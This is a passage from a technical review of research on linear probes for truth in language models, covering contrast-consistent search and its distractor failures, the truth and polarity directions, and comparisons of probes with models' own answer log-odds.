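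Contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't find a unique direction. Roger ran it repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, and found 20 directions with similar accuracy on most datasets. For UnifiedQA, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Burns agreed that the direction wasn't unique, but was more interested in whether these directions sort the questions the same way. If they do, they may all carry parts of one signal. When Roger removed the difference between the average true and false states, both CCS and logistic regression fell to chance accuracy, which suggests a single direction contained all the information a linear probe could use.

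### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would find irrelevant features by adding some. They used film reviews with the endings "positive" and "negative", and randomly appended "Banana" to the text of half the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the reviews with "Banana" from those with "Shed".

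It isn't obvious how a linear probe could classify pairs by the extra word, because both texts in a pair end in the same one. If the word only added a fixed vector, it would shift both probabilities the same way and violate consistency. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its two values within a pair are always opposite, and it averages zero after both "positive" and "negative", so normalization leaves it unchanged. A CCS probe on this coordinate classifies every "Banana" pair one way and every "Shed" pair the other.

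This result can't be due to the expected label, because "Banana" and "Shed" came after the label. But the expected label could explain the result of the next experiment. Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The text ended with "I think it is" and a label. In Chinchilla, the CCS predictions matched Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. T5-11B behaved similarly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions, did so less reliably, and only when her opinion was repeated several times.

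A model that takes this prompt literally should predict that the speaker will repeat Alice's answer, which is often the wrong label for the review. CCS followed the answer that the prompt made likely, as the log-odds view predicts. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the probe detects only whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know which label Chinchilla gave the higher probability, and to express Alice's opinion in words that don't repeat the label.

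A third experiment used no repeated words. Its prompt described Alice, who sorts short texts by topic but gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, and the rest gave the correct topic. Methods based on clustering or on the direction of greatest variation mostly found the correct topic. The activations formed four groups, which reflected both the correct choice and whether the text was about a company, so they still contained information about the correct answer. CCS remained accurate on T5-FLAN-XXL, unlike on Chinchilla.

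Even here the meaning of "true" is debatable. The completed text reports Alice's choice, so it may be a true report about her even when it gives the wrong topic. A latent truth variable could therefore follow her answers.

Logistic regression performed well in all of these experiments, so the information about the reviews was available, but CCS had no means of selecting it over a more prominent feature. Prominence also depends on the wording of the prompt. On *TruthfulQA*, CCS probes for Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, although the questions and answers stayed the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a long conversation can also disrupt directions found by CCS, and that many of these directions classified even generic questions badly.

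### Removing distractions and checking opposites

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization as a fix. They average the two states in each pair, which cancels whatever is opposite in them, such as the label and the truth of the completed text. The average keeps what the two texts share, such as "Banana" or Alice's opinion. They cluster the pairs by these averages, then normalize the two halves separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, the combined coordinate from the earlier example is 1 after every "positive", so subtracting the average for that half removes it.

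They tested this mainly on Mistral-7B, with film reviews.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

These are large improvements, and cluster normalization also reduced the harm from random words in five other models. But it didn't make CCS less sensitive to prompt wording. On claims that often involve misconceptions, CCS on Mistral-7B was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalization, it was 65% and 76% accurate.

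Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Few of the ordinary CCS probes for Mistral-7B predicted Alice's opinion, though most were close to chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result of the company experiment in three models, in which CCS was accurate with either kind of normalization. So the results for Chinchilla don't hold for every model.

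Cluster normalization can remove an expectation that comes from Alice, because her opinion is the same in both halves of a pair, but not one that comes from the question itself. After "Are cats mammals?", both truth and expectation favor "Yes" over "No", so both cancel in the pair's average and neither affects the clusters. The method therefore leaves the original ambiguity between truth and the expected answer.

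Polarity-aware CCS, from Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, has a different purpose. It tests whether a probe treats opposite statements coherently, and does not aim to make the probe more accurate. The statements are "safe" or "harmful" claims about social groups, rather than neutral facts. Each is followed by "Yes" and by "No", so a pair of opposites yields four scores. A coherent probe should score the safe statement with "Yes" about the same as the harmful one with "No". One measure, polar consistency, checks for this match. The other, the contradiction index, is

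p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

The index is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, the scores for the safe statement are 0.92 and 0.08 and those for the harmful one are 0.11 and 0.89, so the index is only 0.17. However, a probe that consistently accepts the harmful statement and rejects the safe one also gets a low index, so the index doesn't show which statement is true.

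Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the swap changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while rephrasing the opposites changed them by 0.03 and 0.07. This suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word.

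The control makes it less likely that these probes rely on surface features, but it doesn't separate truth from the expected answer word, because negating a statement should reverse both if the model understands "not".

### The bearing on the two views

The log-odds view can explain most successes of CCS, because the probability of the appended word satisfies both losses. The best evidence for this view is the Alice experiment, though repeated words may account for that result. The view is harder to reconcile with the results for T5 and UnifiedQA, whose encoders separated right from wrong completions better than the models' answers did. But an encoder can represent that a word is out of place without enabling the decoder to answer well, so these results don't establish a latent truth variable either.

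The two accounts may also overlap. The mismatch signal in the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues resembles a violated expectation. So a direction that tracks how unexpected "No" is could likewise be the start of a truth estimate, if it affects later claims. CCS only finds directions, so it can't test whether they have this effect.

A better test would use questions where a model's answer log-odds favor the wrong word, and check which word CCS favors. Models fine-tuned to answer falsely provide such cases, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) reports that probes trained without labels can still track the truth in those models' middle layers.

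## Truth and negation: the two-dimensional subspace

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and some rank the false ones above the true ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler) argues that both kinds of statement share a general truth direction, t_G, but that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix it with a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, along which negation reverses the order of true and false statements. The failures could also arise if the model had no general representation of truth, or had one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

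### Four statements about Paris

Their model describes the state a at the last token of a statement as a sum:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average state for statements of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every topic.

| Statement | τ | p | τp | State minus μ |
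|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

Going from the false affirmative statement to the true one changes the state by 2(t_G + t_P), apart from the difference between individual sentences. The truth direction for affirmative statements is therefore t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements the change from false to true is 2(t_G − t_P), so their truth direction is t_N = t_G − t_P. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

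t_G = ½(t_A + t_N), t_P = ½(t_A − t_N)

The word "not" also changes the state by itself, but μ includes this change because affirmative and negated statements have separate averages. So t_P separates true from false statements within each polarity, in opposite orders for affirmative and negated statements, and doesn't mark whether a sentence contains "not".

Bürger and colleagues find the two vectors by least squares, which means choosing them to minimize the sum of squared distances between the actual states and the states that the formula gives. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is a pair of averages:

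- t_G = average of τ(a − μ)
- t_P = average of τp(a − μ)

The first average is half the difference between the mean true state and the mean false state. On balanced data, t_G therefore has the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together. The two-dimensional model adds an explanation of what goes wrong when the training data contains only affirmative or only negated statements.

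### What t_P represents

The product τp is +1 for both statements that mention France and −1 for both that mention Japan. Its sign shows whether the subject and the attribute match if we ignore "not". We can therefore read t_P as a direction for association, the feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed to explain why training on negated statements helps.

The probability of the last word has the same pattern of signs, so we can't tell from the four statements whether t_P reflects a stored link between Paris and France or the probability the model assigned to the word "France".

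Number comparisons provide some support for the association reading. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. They infer that the model treats these sentences as neither affirmative nor negated, although they are grammatically affirmative. A simpler explanation would be that t_P represents association. Fifty-one and sixty-seven don't belong together the way Paris and France do, whether the comparison is true or false, so we would not expect the statements to separate along t_P.

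But association can't be the only feature that reverses, because "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B. A feature for "the first number is the larger one" would produce this result, because the first number is larger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. Other types of statement may have their own reversing features.

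### Why a probe inverts

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P. To score a new statement, we take the dot product of this direction with the statement's state, measured from μ. Suppose t_G and t_P are orthogonal and have lengths G and P. The average scores are then

- affirmative statements: τ(G² + P²)
- negated statements: τ(G² − P²)

True affirmative statements always score higher than false ones, because the truth term and the association term both favor the true statement. On negated statements the two terms have opposite signs, so the longer vector determines whether true or false statements score higher. With t_G fixed at length 1, the scores are as follows.

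| Length of t_P | Affirmative: true, false | Negated: true, false | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, −5 | −3, 3 | The probe inverts |
| 1 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | The probe is at chance |
| 0.5 | 1.25, −1.25 | 0.75, −0.75 | The probe transfers, with a smaller gap |

The result for negated statements doesn't require t_G and t_P to be orthogonal, because the cross terms cancel: (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = G² − P².

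Individual statements scatter around these averages, so the AUROC on negated statements falls gradually from near 1 to near 0 as t_P grows relative to t_G. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Because "not" shifts the average state, a threshold fitted on affirmative statements may classify most negated statements the same way, even if the probe ranks them correctly.

A different training method doesn't remove the problem. In affirmative data τ and τp are equal on every example, so the labels don't determine whether a probe should use t_G or t_P. Logistic regression will use whichever mixture of the two separates the training examples best. Adding negated statements resolves the ambiguity, because τ and τp have opposite signs on them.

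### Evidence from LLaMA3-8B

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics: cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and general science. They made a negated version of each set by inserting "not". For the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, they took the states from layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

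At this layer, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. In a stricter test, the vectors were fitted without one topic and then tested on it. The AUROC for t_G was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the formula requires.

These results show that t_G and t_P are useful, but two directions might not be enough. To count the directions, Bürger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They averaged the true states and the false states separately in each dataset and subtracted the dataset's mean from each average, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. With affirmative statements only, one direction explained about 60% of the remaining variation. With affirmative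 and negated statements, two directions explained more than 60%, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. No prominent third direction appeared when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or".

This is good evidence that two directions dominate at this layer, though it comes from few independent vectors. In a dataset that is half true and half false, the two averages are mirror images around the mean, so each type of statement contributes only six distinct directions, one per topic. The 60% also leaves a substantial share of the variance unexplained, and the same two directions explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw states before averaging.

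Some of the remainder carries information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane of t_G and t_P from the training states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It failed on other topics, so it probably relied on something specific to cities. But when they added statements joined by "and" to its training data, the probe also worked on joined statements about other topics, which suggests that such statements share a further direction. Bürger and colleagues consider this direction minor, because t_G alone already separates true from false joined statements well, and they claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

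They found a similar plane in five other models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. Since the base model has had no instruction tuning, the plane can't depend on that stage of training.

### Comparison with other probes

Affirmative and negated statements also need different thresholds, so Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It finds t_G by least squares, then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction that distinguishes the two polarities. A final logistic regression classifies a statement as true or false from its positions along these two directions. TTPD uses t_P only to keep association out of t_G.

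They trained TTPD and three other probes on affirmative and negated statements. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Test for LLaMA3-8B | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mass-mean probe | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | 93.9 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 84.8 |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 93.8 | 79 | 90.5 | 73 |

On new topics, logistic regression did at least as well as TTPD, so modeling polarity explicitly offers no advantage there once the training data is balanced. TTPD was only slightly better than the mass-mean probe, as we would expect if their directions are nearly the same and TTPD mainly improves the threshold.

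The weak result for CCS is more surprising. Each contrast pair in this test was a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the model, these states are t_G + t_P and −t_G + t_P after normalization. The association term t_P is the same in both, but CCS looks for a feature that takes opposite values, so it should find t_G instead. Its accuracy on new topics had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so it evidently often settled on a worse direction.

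In the role-play test, LLaMA3-8B wrote replies as characters who sometimes had a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers picked out 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies from the 208 it wrote. The direction t_G separated the lies from the truthful replies with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with 0.86 for the direction from logistic regression. So t_G transferred from short statements in the model's input to replies the model wrote.

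However, most lies came from prompts that gave the character an incentive to lie, so a probe could have detected the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked this with honest replies to such prompts, but they had only six. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average, and the mass-mean probe classified all six correctly.

### Two dimensions as a stage of processing

Bürger and colleagues analyzed one layer in each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of their main model, and measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

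If the directions are roughly orthogonal, these shares are approximately proportional to the squares of the directions' lengths. On that assumption, t_P is nearly twice as long as t_G at layer 7, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. This fits the inversion that Poulis and colleagues found in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12 the two lengths are equal, so the probe should perform near chance on negated statements, and the affirmative direction that Bürger and colleagues found at that layer failed to separate them. In later layers t_G is longer, and the probes transfer to negated statements.

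Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects "a stage of transition" in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They also find that probes for simple facts point in different directions in early layers but in much more similar directions in late ones, as we would expect if the model settles on a stable truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same transition in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became orthogonal, and in later layers they aligned. In the two-dimensional model, the dot product of t_A and t_N is G² − P², so it goes from negative through zero to positive as t_G becomes larger than t_P. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a language model may form more general abstractions as it processes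 a text.

Bürger and colleagues' method for choosing layers may have favored the transition. They looked for the layer where true and false statements within each dataset were farthest apart relative to their spread. For orthogonal directions, the squared separation is proportional to G² + P² for both polarities. This sum is large where both directions are strong, and a layer where only t_G is strong gets no advantage. In LLaMA2-13B, they chose layer 14, close to layer 12, where Marks and Tegmark had found the orthogonal pattern in the base model.

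The results are compatible, since *Truth is Universal* claimed universality across models and topics, not across layers. But they do show that the plane isn't fixed throughout the network. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity. This is slightly misleading, because a feature for polarity alone couldn't separate true from false affirmative statements, as association could. The falling share of variance also doesn't mean that association is gone by layer 16, since a probe may still be able to read a direction that explains little variance.

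### A test in a small model

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested the same idea in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper, by a single independent author, covers 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters but reports the polarity test for only this one.

Each fact appeared in four versions, like the statements about Paris. At layer 14 of 28, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, t_G, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. Layer 14 therefore contained information about whether the negated statements were true, even though the probe trained on affirmative statements mostly ranked the false ones above the true ones.

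Vicidomini also reports that the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If these two vectors are equally long, then t_G and t_P are orthogonal, and the cosine gives the ratio of their lengths:

P/G = √((1 − cos)/(1 + cos)) = √(1.415/0.585) ≈ 1.56

So t_P was about one and a half times as long as t_G, which explains the inversion. It also suggests that association still dominated halfway through this small model's layers, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B t_G had caught up with t_P by layer 12 of 32. One measurement in one small model can't establish a trend with size, but it fits the pattern that Marks and Tegmark found in the LLaMA-2 family.

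Vicidomini also recovered t_P without labeling the polarity of any statement. The method takes the difference between the states of the true and false sentences in each of many matched pairs, then finds the direction in which these differences are largest overall. Swapping "true" and "false" in a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't affect the result. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

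The formula explains why the method found t_P. The differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal and both polarities are equally common, the average squared size of the differences along a unit vector v is

4[(t_G · v)² + (t_P · v)²]

This is greatest along whichever of the two vectors is longer, so the method should return association in layers where t_P is longer and truth in layers where t_G is. A researcher who looks for truth by following the largest differences could easily find association instead, even in data with many negations.

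### A separate feature or an XOR?

If we write truth, association and negation as yes-or-no features, each is the exclusive or (XOR) of the other two, meaning it is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". For example, a statement is true if either its subject and attribute match or it contains "not", and false if both or neither hold. The product τp expresses association as the XOR of truth and negation, but we could equally express truth as the XOR of association and negation, so we can't tell from the algebra which feature the model computes first.

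The order of the layers suggests that association comes first. A model can look up whether Paris and France belong together without considering "not", and then use "not" to reverse the result. It can't do this by adding association and negation, since no weighted sum of the two is high for exactly the true statements. It needs a nonlinear step. Let m be +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, with p for polarity as before. Then

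τ = mp = max(0, m + p) + max(0, −m − p) − 1

For "Paris is not in Japan", both m and p are −1, so the formula gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct. For "Paris is not in France", m is 1 and p is −1, so it gives −1. Two simple neurons in a feed-forward block would be enough for this calculation, so a transformer could do it easily, but real models may do it differently.

t_P may instead be a by-product of how the model computes truth. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* proposes that a model computes each feature slightly differently when another feature is present, because both rely on some of the same attention heads and neurons. If the truth vector changes a little when a sentence contains "not", half the difference between its two versions would count as t_P, even though the model had no separate feature for association.

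The post reports that linear probes could read XORs with no obvious use, such as the XOR of whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana". A probe's ability to read t_P is therefore weak evidence that the model has a use for it.

But if t_P were a by-product of this kind, the two versions of the truth vector would be nearly the same, and t_P would be much shorter than t_G. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P was longer than t_G, and true affirmative statements lay in roughly the opposite direction from true negated ones. A small variation in a truth feature can't produce that, though it could still account for what is left of t_P in later layers.

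Another commenter on the post points out that a model may need an XOR with "not" to capture the word's effect. On this account, the useful XOR is t_G, which the model computes from association. The commenter also expects useful features to be more prominent than incidental ones. By that standard, association is the main feature early on, and truth is later.

Intervening on the plane could test this account, but Bürger and colleagues left that for future work. If later layers combine association with "not", adding t_P in an early layer should make the model more likely to judge an affirmative statement true and a negated statement false. Adding t_G should make it more likely to judge either kind true. If t_P were only a by-product, adding it might have little effect on the model's judgments, or the same effect on affirmative and negated statements.

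### What the three views make of this

Probes that use affirmative statements and early layers mostly detect association, which gives the correlate view a specific example. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right to doubt that such a classifier had found truth. But t_G doesn't reverse with association, and it works on topics absent from its training data. Anyone who holds that t_G is also a correlate must name a property that flips when a statement is negated. Common belief does, so it is still a candidate.

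The latent-variable view predicts a direction like t_G, but its best-developed mechanism fits t_P at least as well. The toy language of Ravfogel and colleagues has no word for "not", so association and truth are the same thing in it. Explaining t_G requires a further step that reverses the result for negated statements. A model has a plausible reason to learn this step, because someone who wrongly denies that Paris is in France is as unreliable as someone who wrongly places it in Japan. The toy-language experiments with small transformers could not have shown whether this reason is strong enough for a model to learn the step.

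On the log-odds view, the difference u_True − u_False gives only one axis. If the model handles "not" correctly, its log-odds have the sign of τ in all four cases, so they could correspond to t_G but not to t_P, which has the sign of τp. t_P could then be an earlier result that the model uses to work out its answer. This fits the order of the layers, but it also means that an accurate probe on affirmative statements may be reading that earlier result rather than a preference for "True".

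The words "Yes" and "No" may behave differently from "True" and "False". In English, someone who agrees that Paris isn't in Japan can say either "Yes, that's right" or "No, it isn't". The "No" in the second reply reflects the lack of association between Paris and Japan rather than the truth of the statement. A model trained on such conversations could therefore have log-odds for "Yes" over "No" that partly follow t_P, even if its log-odds for "True" over "False" follow t_G. Comparing the two pairs on negated statements would show whether a single direction can serve for all affirmation tokens.

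## Whether probes detect more than the model's own answer log-odds

If a truth direction encodes only the answer log-odds, a probe along it should rank statements no better than the log-odds do. Researchers can test this by scoring the same statements both ways. A probe that does better must be using something else, which may not be truth. Most probes can learn correlates of truth from their labeled examples, while the log-odds usually come from a model that has seen few or no examples. We therefore need to know the cause of a probe's advantage as well as its size.

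### Most disagreements involve uncertainty

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where a probe disagrees with the model's own answer. In the paper's illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

They tested two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowd workers. SciQ contains science exam questions, for which they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer. The probe was a linear classifier applied to the last layer's state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The table gives accuracies in percent.

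| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, own answer | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, own answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-J, weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the cases by whether each method gave the correct answer a probability below one-third, above two-thirds, or in between. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was uncertain. Only CREAK had a significant number of cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

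The probes were also better calibrated, so their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to this, but training also explains some of it. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ.

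Averaging the two methods beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the model's answers carried some information that the probe lacked. Liu and colleagues infer that the model must encode part of this information nonlinearly. But the model's answer depends on the state before the answer, while the probe uses the state after it, so the information the probe lacked may just be easier to read at the earlier position.

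Accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. A model could rank every true claim above every false one but still assign "true" a higher probability than "false" every time, which would give it 50% accuracy on balanced data. GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK could reflect this or an inability to tell the claims apart. The threshold doesn't matter on SciQ, because the model compares two answers to the same question. The probe's advantage there was only 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 4.5 for GPT-J.

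### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the threshold problem by measuring only rankings. For each question they collect many plausible answers, score each one, and compute

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

An external scoring function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

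The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the dataset's correct answer if it was missing. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, labeled the answers by comparing them with the correct one.

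The internal function was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues chose training questions that the model answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They wanted the probe to learn to compare answers to the same question. Otherwise, it might only learn to detect whether the model could answer the question.

They compared the probe with three external functions. Two used the probability of generating the answer, with and without a correction for its length. The third, called P(True), is the one that matters for the log-odds view. The prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and the softmax covers only those two letters:

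P(True) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)))

This rises whenever z_A − z_B rises, so P(True) ranks answers exactly as the log-odds of "A" over "B" do.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external functions in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap between the probe and the best external function was 40% (for example, 0.70 against 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose P(True) scores were much closer to the probe's.

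In their example from Gemma, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the published P(True) scores.

| Answer | Correct? | P(True) | Log-odds of "A" over "B" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 3.9 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 2.5 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 3.9 | 0.065 |
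| BMW | No | 0.941 | 2.8 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | −1.1 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | very low | 0.002 |

The six answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. P(True) ranks the correct answer higher in five of these pairs, so its K is 0.625, while the probe does so in all eight. However, every probe score is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a classifier using that threshold would reject all six answers.

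For 9% of the questions, none of the model's sampled answers was correct, but when the correct answer was added, the probe scored it above all the incorrect ones. This result compares the probe with what the model generates. The log-odds view is about the model's verdict on an answer it has been shown, so only the comparison with P(True) tests that view.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues give a simpler explanation for such gaps. They gave Qwen3 models a YES-or-NO logic task with 600 sets of premises. Each set had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed from it by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

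Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its log-odds for YES were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.964. Villuri and colleagues held out one of the 30 argument forms at a time, so they always tested the probe on a form absent from its training data.

The log-odds were positive on every trial, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues corrected this by fitting a threshold on 29 forms of argument and applying it to the remaining one. The model's answer then counted as YES only if the log-odds were above about 2.93, meaning that YES was more than about 19 times as probable as NO. This raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median of the log-odds as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that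 half of the conclusions were valid.

Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. With four examples, the average log-odds fell to almost zero and accuracy rose to about 81%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials compared. The examples mostly moved the threshold and did little to help the model distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the fitted threshold closed 31 of the 39.8 percentage points between the probe and the model's original answers. The AUROC gap of about 0.08 must have another cause, because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

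The gap almost disappears in larger models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of log-odds with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free answers were less accurate because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. For the 4B and 8B models, the probe's AUROC exceeds that of the log-odds by so little that the 95% intervals for the difference barely exclude zero. On this task, the larger models' log-odds therefore contain nearly all the information about validity that a linear probe can find.

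However, the gap can't be large when both scores are close to 1. The probes also differ slightly, since the smallest model's probe uses the state at the answer token and the others use the state at the last token of the prompt. The probes also partly detect plausibility. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B given only the conclusion, without the premises, still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full probe. If the model's answer depends less on plausibility than the probe does, some of the probe's advantage doesn't come from detecting validity.

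Validity also isn't the same as factual truth. "All fish can fly, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. The models had to compare the conclusion with the premises in the prompt, while a statement such as "Paris is in Japan" requires them to recall a fact. The probe did worst on invalid conclusions in which one name replaced another, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.81, and these were the closest to ordinary factual mistakes. We can't assume the gap would be equally small for factual statements.

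### Threshold offset, misaligned readout, or no signal

Villuri and colleagues compare the ranking from the log-odds with the ranking from a probe to distinguish three situations in which a model gives the same answer to everything. Suppose a model answers YES to two valid and two invalid conclusions. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Log-odds: valid; invalid | Probe: valid; invalid | Remedy |
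|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | 7, 6; 4, 3 | 1, 1; −1, −1 | Subtract 5 from the log-odds |
| Misaligned readout | 6, 4; 6, 4 | 1, 1; −1, −1 | Use the hidden states |
| No signal | 6, 4; 6, 4 | 1, −1; 1, −1 | None |

When the model's errors come from a threshold offset, its log-odds are still higher for every true conclusion than for every false one. Subtracting 5 from log-odds of 7, 6, 4 and 3 gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which makes all four answers correct. This case is consistent with the log-odds view, because a probe that detects only the log-odds would classify all four conclusions correctly even though the model gets two of them wrong.

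When the readout is misaligned, valid and invalid conclusions have the same log-odds, so no log-odds threshold separates them better than chance. The model's activations still separate them, but not along the direction that determines the answer, as with the fourth coordinate in the earlier invented example. A probe that distinguishes them therefore can't be measuring the output log-odds.

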